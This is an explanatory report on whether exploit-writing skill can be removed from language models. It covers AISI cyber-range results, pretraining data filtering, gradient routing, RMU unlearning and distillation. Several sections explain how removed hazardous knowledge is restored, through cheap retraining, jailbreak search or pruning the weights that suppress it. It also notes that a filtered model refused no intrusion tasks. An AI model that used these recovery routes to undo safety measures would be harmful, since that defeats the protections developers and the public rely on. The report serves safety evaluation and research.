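AISI tested the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), dated 8 December, concludes that the open-weight model had reached the level of Anthropic's best model from June. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that, starting inside the Doing Life network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In an advanced version, where the attacker starts outside with no passwords, K3.1 Pro completed the attack once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got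 no further than step 21 of 23.

Each model tried 12 times to complete Zero Energy, a network with no known route in, and neither succeeded. With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the two models. AISI's networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Results from different months are hard to compare, even for one model on one network. In July, when AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos 5 had not completed Doing Life, and its best attempt ended at step 21. By December the limit was 200 million, which may be why Mythos 5 succeeded twice. A comparison of filtered and unfiltered models would need the same token limit for both.

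The range tests are relevant to separability mainly because they measure intrusion. Moonshot had removed security data from two stages of training, and the model still attacked these networks about as well as Mythos 5. Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on The Last Ones after Anthropic avoided cyber tasks. Two developers thus reached roughly the same intrusion skill with different models and methods, which is moderate evidence that the skill comes with general ability at long computer tasks. The evidence is weaker because AISI did not also test the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, which might have done much better.

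The December tests also show that this degree of filtering offers little protection. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into cooperating. A successful run cost about $42.

AISI did not test exploit-writing, the skill on which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed most. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would show whether it has a similar gap, and Kimi K3's existing result on that test is an independent baseline.

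## Can a skill be kept out by filtering what a model learns from?

Moonshot removed security data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which left in place whatever the model had learned about exploits in pretraining. Filtering can start earlier, with the pretraining text, so that the model never learns from the unwanted material. Researchers have tried this with hazardous biology, medicine and viral proteins, and it removed much of the targeted ability with little loss elsewhere. Exploit-writing is harder to filter out, because a model might be able to build the skill from what it learns about ordinary programming.

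### How data filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This is the biology experiment that the Singapore Consensus cites.

O'Brien and colleagues used example papers to define what to filter out. The papers had been collected for the WMDP benchmark, 24,453 of them on hazardous biology and 66,360 on ordinary biology. The researchers used a language model to draw up a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from most of the hazardous papers. Any training document that contained at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a small model they had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to be hazardous. They removed documents that scored above a threshold. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the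 blocklist caught, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. Even the version with the classifier added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

They then trained every model from scratch and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same design. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering leaves less text, so the filtered models trained on a little of theirs twice to reach the same total. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse only because it had trained for less time.

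Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because removing a document also discards its harmless sentences, and keeping a mostly harmless one leaves any hazardous passage in the training data. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can mean a disease or a malicious program. When it flagged a token, they either left the token visible but stopped the model from learning to predict it, or replaced it with a blank.

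Models can learn a lot from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A model could similarly learn exploit techniques from fragments in bug reports and forum posts that a document filter would pass as harmless.

### How a poor filter distorts the result

If a filter misses hazardous text, the model keeps some of the skill, so the share removed, r, comes out too low and the skill looks harder to separate than it is. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents. Suppose a developer's training data contains 20 trillion tokens, of which one in a thousand concerns exploits. A filter that catches 98% of that material lets through 400 million tokens. That is more than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used when they later tried to teach their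 filtered models the missing biology.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of such mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. When the labels were mostly right, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold, so that the filter removed more text of every kind, could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but the model then did worse on everything else.

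False alarms also favour the inseparability claim, because removing harmless documents can damage other skills. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. An equally imprecise filter for exploits would remove debugging guides and reports of ordinary bugs, making the model worse at programming. The developer might then blame entanglement for a loss that the bad filter caused.

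Other errors make the claim look weaker than it is. A filter might remove exam-style questions along with the hazardous facts, so the model does badly on the test because it doesn't know the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered model and its unfiltered twin on about 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on hazardous biology, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them. The text that replaces the removed documents may also be better, which would hide some of the harm that filtering does to other skills.

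A filter can score well in tests and still fail to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate classifier in their tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on all the pretraining text, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the classifier did well in tests because the test documents were artificial and differed from real pretraining documents. If Anthropic had tried only this filter, it might have concluded that filtering could not remove the knowledge.

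### What filtering removed from biology models

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with two versions of the WMDP questions. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt shows all four answers together. In the other, the testers calculate the probability the model gives each answer when it is presented separately, so the model can't rule out implausible answers by comparing them. Guessing scores about 25% on both. The general score averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

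| Training text | Multiple choice | Answers shown singly | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the blocklist alone, r is about 0.42 on the multiple-choice test and about 1 on the test that showed each answer singly. The second figure is probably a better measure of knowledge, because a model can gain points on multiple-choice questions by spotting which answer looks right. Choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but some of these clues probably remained. However, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing when the answers appeared singly, so that test could not have shown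 a large loss.

The blocklist lowered the general average by half a point. The version with the classifier raised it by nearly two points, but almost all of that came from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. On the other three tests, the average barely changed. A generally weaker model would have scored lower on those tests too, so O'Brien and colleagues removed this knowledge selectively.

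Anthropic had a similar but smaller success. Using only the smaller classifier, Chen and colleagues lowered the hazardous-knowledge score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which makes r about 0.33. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary science, though the results for mathematics were noisy. Their unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, scoring less than nine points above guessing.

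Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best post-training protections. Retraining on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly broke the other protections.

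That is impressive next to other methods, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would have more trouble finding good data than paying for computing. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous biology data would probably be harder to assemble. This argument is much weaker for cyberattack skills, because people freely publish exploits and competition write-ups, and Zhuo and colleagues needed only 486 successful practice sessions to improve a model's hacking considerably.

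Filtering removed hazardous facts from the models, but they could still understand and apply those facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This is a serious weakness of filtering as a safeguard against exploit-writing, because an AI agent that can search the web can look up techniques. An auditor should therefore test a filtered model both with and without internet access.

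### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Since the most capable models are the ones that cause concern, the trend with size matters more than the result at any one size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much computing power the filter had in effect wasted. Let L(C) be the error of an unfiltered model on medical text after training with computation C. If a filtered model trained with the same computation has error ℓ, then

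slowdown = C / L⁻¹(ℓ)

where L⁻¹(ℓ) is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. The slowdown grew with model size for both documents and single tokens, and the earlier figures of 30 and 7,000 come from the largest models.

These slowdowns raise a model's error less than their size suggests, because error falls slowly as computation grows. If error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by about 56% and a 30-fold slowdown by about 19%. A developer that increases its computation fivefold each year would make up for the 30-fold slowdown in about two years and the 7,000-fold slowdown in about five and a half. On these assumptions, filtering documents would delay the skill but not prevent it.

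Roland and colleagues saw the same trend when they withheld Lisp code and text on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and they offer a plausible explanation. Small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can learn from any text. Large models also learn the details of each subject, which they can only get from text about it, so larger models lose more when that text is missing.

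The trend also holds outside ordinary language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins reduced the models' ability with those proteins more in larger models, and hardly changed their ability to predict non-viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

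The filtered models still got better at viral tasks as they grew. On a test of predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, their correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.071 from the smallest model to the largest, although their training data contained no viral proteins. That was about 36% of the unfiltered models' rise of 0.196. Filtering can therefore become more effective, measured against an otherwise identical unfiltered model, even as the filtered model becomes more capable.

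Further training on permitted material recovered more of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed 33%. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained clearly behind.

Training on the viral sequences themselves restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in "Deep Ignorance" would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

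Nobody knows whether the trend holds for models as large as today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful given in the prompt.

### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Another approach, training-time localisation, keeps the unwanted text in training but controls where the model stores what it learns from it. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the subject, confines learning about the subject to that part, and deletes it after training. Roland and colleagues' detachable blocks work this way. The approach grew out of gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Each training example produces a gradient, a set of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that example. Gradient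 routing blocks some of those changes, depending on how the developer has labelled the example.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They divided the weights θ into a reserved part and a general part. When an example belonged to the unwanted subject, they let it change only the reserved part:

∇θ = (∇θ reserved, 0)

When an example was clearly harmless, Shilov and colleagues switched the reserved weights off, so the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled examples could update all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The 2024 version of the method blocked the learning signal at an earlier point in the calculation, which disturbed the rest of the network more and let more of the unwanted knowledge leak into it.

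Their first experiment used Spanish as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved about 3% of the units in each layer for Spanish. When they deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, data filtering failed quickly, because the model learned Spanish from the stories the filter had missed. Localisation failed more slowly, because once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed those weights too. However, the localised model was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one.

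Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the localised model knew less biology than the filtered models did, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Localisation slowed general training by about 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, about the same as for the filtered models. It took only 13 million tokens when a standard unlearning method had been applied to a finished model.

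Roland and colleagues found the same advantage when they labelled only half their data. On the subjects they were trying to remove, the filtered models performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The models with their detachable blocks switched off performed as well as one that had completed 60%.

That tolerance for missing labels would be useful in security, where exploit material is scattered and hard to recognise. But Spanish is unusually easy to isolate, because it has its own vocabulary and a model can write perfect English without it. Exploit-writing and debugging share most of their vocabulary and much of their reasoning. If the reserved weights absorb unlabelled exploits because they resemble the labelled ones, they may absorb debugging too, and deleting them would then make the model worse at programming. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there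 may be no way to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

### Facts can be withheld, but can skills?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering should work when a skill requires precise knowledge found in only a small number of documents, as hazardous biology does. Other researchers had filtered toxic language out of training text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think toxic language is different because anyone who knows a language can be rude in it.

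Exploit-writing only partly fits the rule. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD strung together fragments of existing code, which is a known technique, and a filter could remove much of what people have written about it. But no filter could target splitting an oversized attack across several requests, because that is ordinary problem-solving. The model also had to understand how programs use memory, which it could have learned from textbooks, source code and thousands of routine bug fixes.

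Filtering may fail because a model with the general parts of the skill could work out the missing techniques by trial and error, which is much harder in biology. The model could also improve through reinforcement learning on ordinary coding, even if its training text contained no exploits. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses coding as its example of the conflict between usefulness and safety, because strong coding skills are valuable to customers and also useful in cyberattacks.

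Filters also select text by subject matter. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier selects text about medicine, when ideally it would select text that makes the model better at medicine. The two largely overlapped in their experiments, but they may not in security. A news report about a hack teaches almost nothing about hacking, while a manual on memory allocation may teach a great deal. A filter could therefore remove every document about hacking and still leave the ones most useful for learning it.

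But a model can have the ingredients of a skill without having the skill. In their transfer study, Cheng and colleagues found that training on code did little to help models predict what a program would do, although the two tasks seem closely related. The protein models recovered only part of their lost ability from permitted data. If exploit-writing follows the same pattern, filtering would make a model noticeably worse at it but not incapable of it. That would still refute the strong form of the inseparability claim, provided the model still coded well.

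**No published experiment appears to settle this.** Nobody seems to have filtered security material out of a model's pretraining data and then tested whether the model could write exploits. The closest work, by Roland and colleagues, tested only how well models predicted cybersecurity research papers.

The main obstacle is that the test needs a large model. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or roughly $63,000 at $4 an hour, which a well-funded academic group can afford. But a model of that size would probably fail every realistic exploit task with or without the filter, so comparing the two versions would not show whether filtering had removed the skill. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. A small model also depends heavily on recall, so testing one can't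 show whether a much stronger model would work out the missing techniques by reasoning.

The experiment might be feasible without a large developer if it tests only simple hacking competitions, because an 8-billion-parameter model with security training solved nearly a quarter of the challenges in Zhuo and colleagues' tests. It probably needs a large developer if it tests full exploits. Anthropic has already trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data for its work on weapons, so it would mainly need a new filter and a larger model.

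Testing several filters of increasing width would be more informative than testing one. Maiwald and colleagues used nested filters for viral proteins, and at 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences produced only about 1.6 times the effect. In security, the narrowest filter might remove working exploits and their write-ups, a wider one everything about attacking computers, and the widest most material on how programs handle memory. If the narrowest filter greatly reduced exploit-writing and left debugging intact, that would be strong evidence against the developer's claim about filtering. If only the widest filter reduced exploit-writing, and it also reduced debugging ability, the developer would have a good case. Both twins should go through the same reinforcement learning on ordinary coding before anyone compares them, because the filtered model would be most likely to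 regain the skill during that training.

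## Can the skill be removed from a finished model?

Developers usually find a dangerous skill by testing a trained model. Filtering the data at that point would mean repeating much of the training, so they have good reason to try changing the finished weights instead. Unlearning does this with a short extra round of training. Researchers have used it to make models fail tests of dangerous knowledge, but other researchers have usually restored the knowledge.

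### How RMU works

The best-known method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. In the published version of the paper, the test has 3,668 questions. Experts wrote them about knowledge close to the most dangerous material, so that the test itself would not help anyone build a weapon.

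As a language model processes text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles the activations for dangerous text and tries to leave the rest alone. It needs a forget set of dangerous text and a retain set of harmless text. For the forget set, Li and colleagues used biology papers and security documents from GitHub. For the retain set, they used Wikipedia articles. They then trained the model to minimise

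L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the edited model's activations for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pushes the activations for all dangerous text towards the same long, meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. Only three layers change, but the later layers can't make use of the altered activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues that this lowers the model's confidence in every next token, so that it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

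The original results looked very good. In this table, "general knowledge" means the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both MMLU and WMDP.

| Model | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

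The share removed, r, is between 0.79 and 0.89, and the collateral damage, c, is only one or two points. Other methods did far worse on the same model, Zephyr-7B. SSD, for example, lowered the model's cybersecurity score only to 35.0% and lowered its general knowledge score by 17 points.

RMU's average loss on MMLU was small, but scores fell sharply on the questions about virology and computer security, while those for college-level biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues blame the retain set, because Wikipedia articles give little indication of which security knowledge RMU should keep. They had collected harmless biology and security texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set. Part of the damage to neighbouring subjects therefore came from the choice of retain set, and a developer should rule out that cause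 before blaming entanglement.

Li and colleagues also tried to get the knowledge back. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did little better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks had broken the original model in under 50 steps, but the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They concluded that RMU did more than hide the knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's web page about the project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, went further and described unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

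### The knowledge was still there

Later that year, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contradicted that conclusion. Łucki and colleagues tested the edited Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Brief retraining on harmless text restored most of its biology score and barely affected its general knowledge. The text had almost nothing to do with the hazardous facts, so the model must have kept them. Łucki and colleagues also recovered much of the score without changing any weights, by adapting the kind of jailbreak search that had failed earlier. Their main results cover only biology, because RMU had lowered the cybersecurity score too little for them to measure recovery reliably.

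Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a cleaner test. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them in the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had deleted the remaining facts, the model couldn't work them out from the others. If it had only taught the model not to give this kind of answer, retraining on some of the facts should restore the rest too.

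Most of the knowledge from pretraining survived every removal method Deeb and Roger used. The retrained models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on that knowledge. That figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, for example, a model that only guessed would score 25%, which is 42% of the original's accuracy. A retrained model that reached 88% of the original's accuracy would have recovered about 79% of the original's score above guessing.

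Stronger edits didn't remove the knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought the dates back. This is awkward for a developer who argues that a dangerous skill can be removed only by sacrificing general ability, because the model kept the knowledge even after its general ability was lost.

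Two of the three methods seemed to delete facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented people and birthdays, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then removed them. Retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, close to what guessing would give. They suspect fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If Millidge is right that Mythos Preview learned much of its attack skill late in training, that skill might also be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. But a list of birthdays is much simpler than a skill. Deeb and Roger note that their test doesn't extend to skills such as coding, because nobody can divide coding into parts that teach nothing about one another.

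*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes these failures to the way RMU changes activations, which is mostly along the directions in which they already vary most. Such changes are easy to reverse. The paper proposes a version of RMU that tries to change activations only along the minor directions, where they vary less.

### Removing Perl from Qwen3-8B

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tried to remove a practical skill, writing Perl, from a model. They measured the skill by running the programs the model wrote for 33 problems, with four attempts at each. They allowed an edit to lower the success rates in Python and Bash by at most ten percentage points each, and to raise the model's error on general text by at most 0.05 nats, which makes the average token about 5% less likely.

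Applying RMU to all 36 layers at once weakened the skill slowly at first and then abruptly. The model succeeded on 94% of attempts at the start, 45.5% after 367 training steps, and 11.4% six steps later. A developer who wanted to stop at a particular level of skill during that drop would have had almost no time to do so.

The scoring makes such a collapse look more sudden than it is, because one bad line can ruin a program. Suppose each program has 20 lines and the model gets each line right independently. The success rates would then mean that 99.7% of lines were correct at the start, 96.1% at step 367 and 89.7% at step 373. Per-line accuracy would still have fallen more in the last six steps than in the first 367, so the scoring can't explain all of the suddenness.

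Another method, RepNoise, pushes the activations for target text towards random noise. In all eight runs, Perl performance dropped sharply within a single training step, and continuing the edit lowered success in Bash by 20 to 25 points. Proud and Fram also tracked the likelihood the model assigned to correct Perl solutions, which takes much less work than running programs. This was little use as a warning sign, because the same fall in likelihood accompanied very different losses of working code under different methods.

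They also tried stopping the all-layer edit partway through. In three of five runs, the damage to Bash passed the limit before Perl skill had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the retain set, and all five new runs failed in the same way. These failures don't establish that Perl and Bash are entangled, because the single-layer edits, which changed only layer 6, stayed within the Bash limit in all five runs. At least a shallow removal of Perl was therefore possible without exceeding that limit.

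The type of failure also differed in the pilot runs. The one-layer edit left the model writing recognisable Perl that didn't work, while wider edits often produced empty or unfinished answers. Proud and Fram chose layer 6 and the stopping points with hindsight, and the edits differed in strength and position as well as in the number of layers, so their results don't show that narrow edits are generally better. The narrow edits also didn't last, since eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance in every run.

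Factual knowledge also survived. Proud and Fram used RMU on geography facts in two Qwen models, and the deepest edits made the models much worse at picking the right completion of a sentence. But when asked to judge each candidate with a yes or no, the same models still ranked the true answer first for every fact tested. All 24 versions of this edit damaged other abilities beyond the limits, so the models lost general ability but kept the facts.

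A tester also has to check the weights that people will use. Developers train with high-precision weights but usually release rounded ones, and rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. In some of Proud and Fram's gentler edits, the measured effect was two to seven times smaller in the saved copy than during training. Rounding can also erase the recovery of a removed skill. In their gentlest retraining test, 82% of the regained Perl performance disappeared when they tested the model at lower precision, so an auditor who tested only at that precision could mistake a fragile removal for a durable one.

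### Finding the skill before cutting it out

RMU makes no attempt to find out where a skill is stored. Weight ablation starts with that question. A researcher sets some weights to zero, or replaces them with neutral values, and checks which abilities suffer. Selective pruning uses the same idea to remove a skill. For a set of text D, a common estimate of how much weight wᵢ matters is

importanceᵢ(D) = |wᵢ · ∂L_D/∂wᵢ|

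where L_D is the model's error on that text. The product approximates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. The researcher calculates it once with exploits and once with ordinary code, then deletes the weights that matter a lot for exploits and little for ordinary code. If many weights fit that description, the skill is at least partly separable in the finished model.

Łucki and colleagues used pruning to trace RMU's effect to 0.9% of the weights. Deleting those weights restored much of the biology score that the model had lost. The researchers had found the part of the network that suppressed the knowledge, but this is little evidence of where the knowledge itself was stored.

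Pruning results are easy to misread without a control, because deleting any 1% of a network's weights does some harm and the hardest skills may degrade first. Suppose a researcher deletes the weights that seem to hold exploit-writing, and the exploit score falls by 30 points while the coding score falls by two. If deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers lowers the exploit score by 25 points and the coding score by two, targeting accounts for only five of the 30 points. The control should also cause about as much general damage as the targeted edit, because a less damaging control would make the targeting look more effective than it was.

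Controls are just as useful in recovery tests. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes removing a direction from the activations of several edited models to see whether their WMDP scores would rise. For one method, this recovered 64% of the score lost to unlearning. Removing random directions produced no significant recovery, which is good evidence that the suppression depended on the chosen direction.

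Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding knowledge before removing it. None was clearly better than an untargeted edit or a random control.

Two of the methods break the network's weights into simpler components and delete those that a fact seems to depend on. The first, VPD, failed on all 34 facts that Proud and Fram tried in a model with 67 million parameters. Weak edits left the facts in place, stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or performance on general text, and different facts sometimes led to the same components. The second, tPD, worked better than deleting random components from Qwen3-1.7B, but it lowered accuracy on the targeted film facts only from 90% to between 66% and 70% before other film facts suffered. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but Proud and Fram didn't check how much damage it caused.

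The third method, PISCES, seemed more promising at first. It edits features, which are patterns in the activations that seem to stand for a concept. Proud and Fram used it to try to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland. Retraining restored the knowledge in most of the comparable RMU models but not in the PISCES models. However, several models also resisted retraining when Proud and Fram edited random features as a control. The resistance may have come from the type of edit, in which case choosing the right features did not contribute to it.

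Finally, they reset the numbers that represent particular names at the model's input. Recall of 27 facts fell to 6%, and copying the numbers from a similar model brought it back to about 80%. The copied numbers must have brought much of the knowledge with them, because copying them into a model trained without text about those names also raised its recall, from 3% to 60%. The recovery therefore doesn't establish that the facts were still in the deeper layers. The method is also hard to use on ordinary models. Only one of 307 names checked in Qwen3 had its own token.

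### Training a copy without the skill

A developer can also train a new model to imitate the edited one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with two pairs of skills. They tried to remove Korean from a model that had learned English and Korean. In another model, which had learned all four arithmetic operations, they tried to remove multiplication and division.

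Researchers tested what should have been the best case for removing a skill. They took a model that had the unwanted skill and trained it to copy the outputs of a second model that had never seen the unwanted material, until the two behaved almost identically. When the researchers retrained both on the unwanted skill, the first model relearned it much faster than the second learned it. A new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned the skill about as slowly as the second model. Models that behave almost identically can therefore have very different weights, and a test that looks only at outputs can't detect the difference.

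In practice, a developer who needs unlearning has no clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the skill with ordinary unlearning, then trained a new model on the edited model's outputs. The new model resisted relearning much better than the edited one, sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the first edit. RMU left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a rival method, and copying the RMU model gave weaker results.

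Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged version of the edited one:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_edited + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to throw away. More damage makes the skill harder to relearn, but the repair takes more compute. At the strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of filtering and retraining with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which would greatly help in security, where exploit material is hard to recognise.

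The arithmetic result is more relevant to exploit-writing than the Korean one, since multiplication builds on addition much as exploits build on ordinary programming. Lee and colleagues preserved addition while making multiplication hard to relearn. The result also makes The Decoder's suggestion about Kimi K3 more plausible, because it shows that a model can learn from another model's answers without picking up a skill those answers lack.

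The method was less successful on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP. The hazardous knowledge became harder to restore, but the MMLU score fell by nearly five points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair training, having used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a large developer could test it cheaply while training a small model to imitate a larger one, as many already do to reduce running costs.

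### Keeping the edit away from harmless work

Lee and colleagues repair general ability after damaging it. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to avoid the damage. He takes harmless questions that closely resemble dangerous ones, records the activations they produce, and finds the main directions V in which those activations lie. He then allows only changes to the weights that have no effect along those directions:

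W′ = W + ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

If an activation h lies entirely within V, then (I − VVᵀ)h = 0 and the edit doesn't change the layer's output for h. In the layers Ronchetti edited, V captured 95% of the harmless activity using, on average, only 8% of the available dimensions. That seems to leave plenty of dimensions for removing dangerous knowledge.

The edit changed which questions the models would answer far more than it changed their knowledge. One version of the method cut Qwen3.5-4B's rate of compliance with dangerous questions from 22.5% to 3.9%, but lowered its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B rarely refused anything before or after the edit. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mostly steers models towards refusals they could already give, so in effect it is a safeguard.

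Where the knowledge score fell, general ability fell too. Granite-4.2-3B's cybersecurity score dropped from 38.4% to 28.1%, which makes r about 0.77, but its MMLU score dropped from 52.4% to 32.3%. A less damaging version gave an r of about 0.52 and lowered MMLU by 11 points. Ronchetti also reports that Granite kept more than 99% "accuracy" on harmless questions, but this measures only whether the model answered instead of refusing, not whether its answers were correct.

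Much of Granite's loss seems to have come from the method, although a developer could present the fall in both scores as evidence of entanglement. RMU had lowered Yi-34B's cybersecurity score on the same test by 21 points and its MMLU score by only two. The comparison is limited because RMU's effect was shallow and the models are different.

Ronchetti's recovery test is also too weak to be useful. The edited Qwen3.5-4B didn't regain half of its lost knowledge in 100 steps of retraining, but it had lost so little that regaining half meant answering only about a dozen more of the 1,987 questions correctly.

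### What a failed removal shows

These failures show that current methods can't reliably find or isolate a skill once training is over. They don't establish that the skill is inseparable, because it might still be possible to train a model that learns everything else without it.

Lee and colleagues built a model that could add and subtract but had never learned to multiply, which showed that the skills were separable. But when they trained a second model, which could do all three, to behave exactly like the first, it kept most of its underlying ability to multiply. If they had only tried to edit the second model, they might have concluded that multiplication was inseparable from addition, even though a model that could add but not multiply was easy to build.

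The evidence from biology supports the same conclusion. Retraining on harmless text restored hazardous knowledge in models edited with RMU, but when O'Brien and colleagues retrained models that had been trained on filtered data, using Wikipedia text, they recovered none of it. A likely reason is that ordinary training rewards a network for predicting text but not for storing subjects separately. When Roland and colleagues routed some subjects into detachable blocks from the start of training, they could later remove those subjects with little loss.

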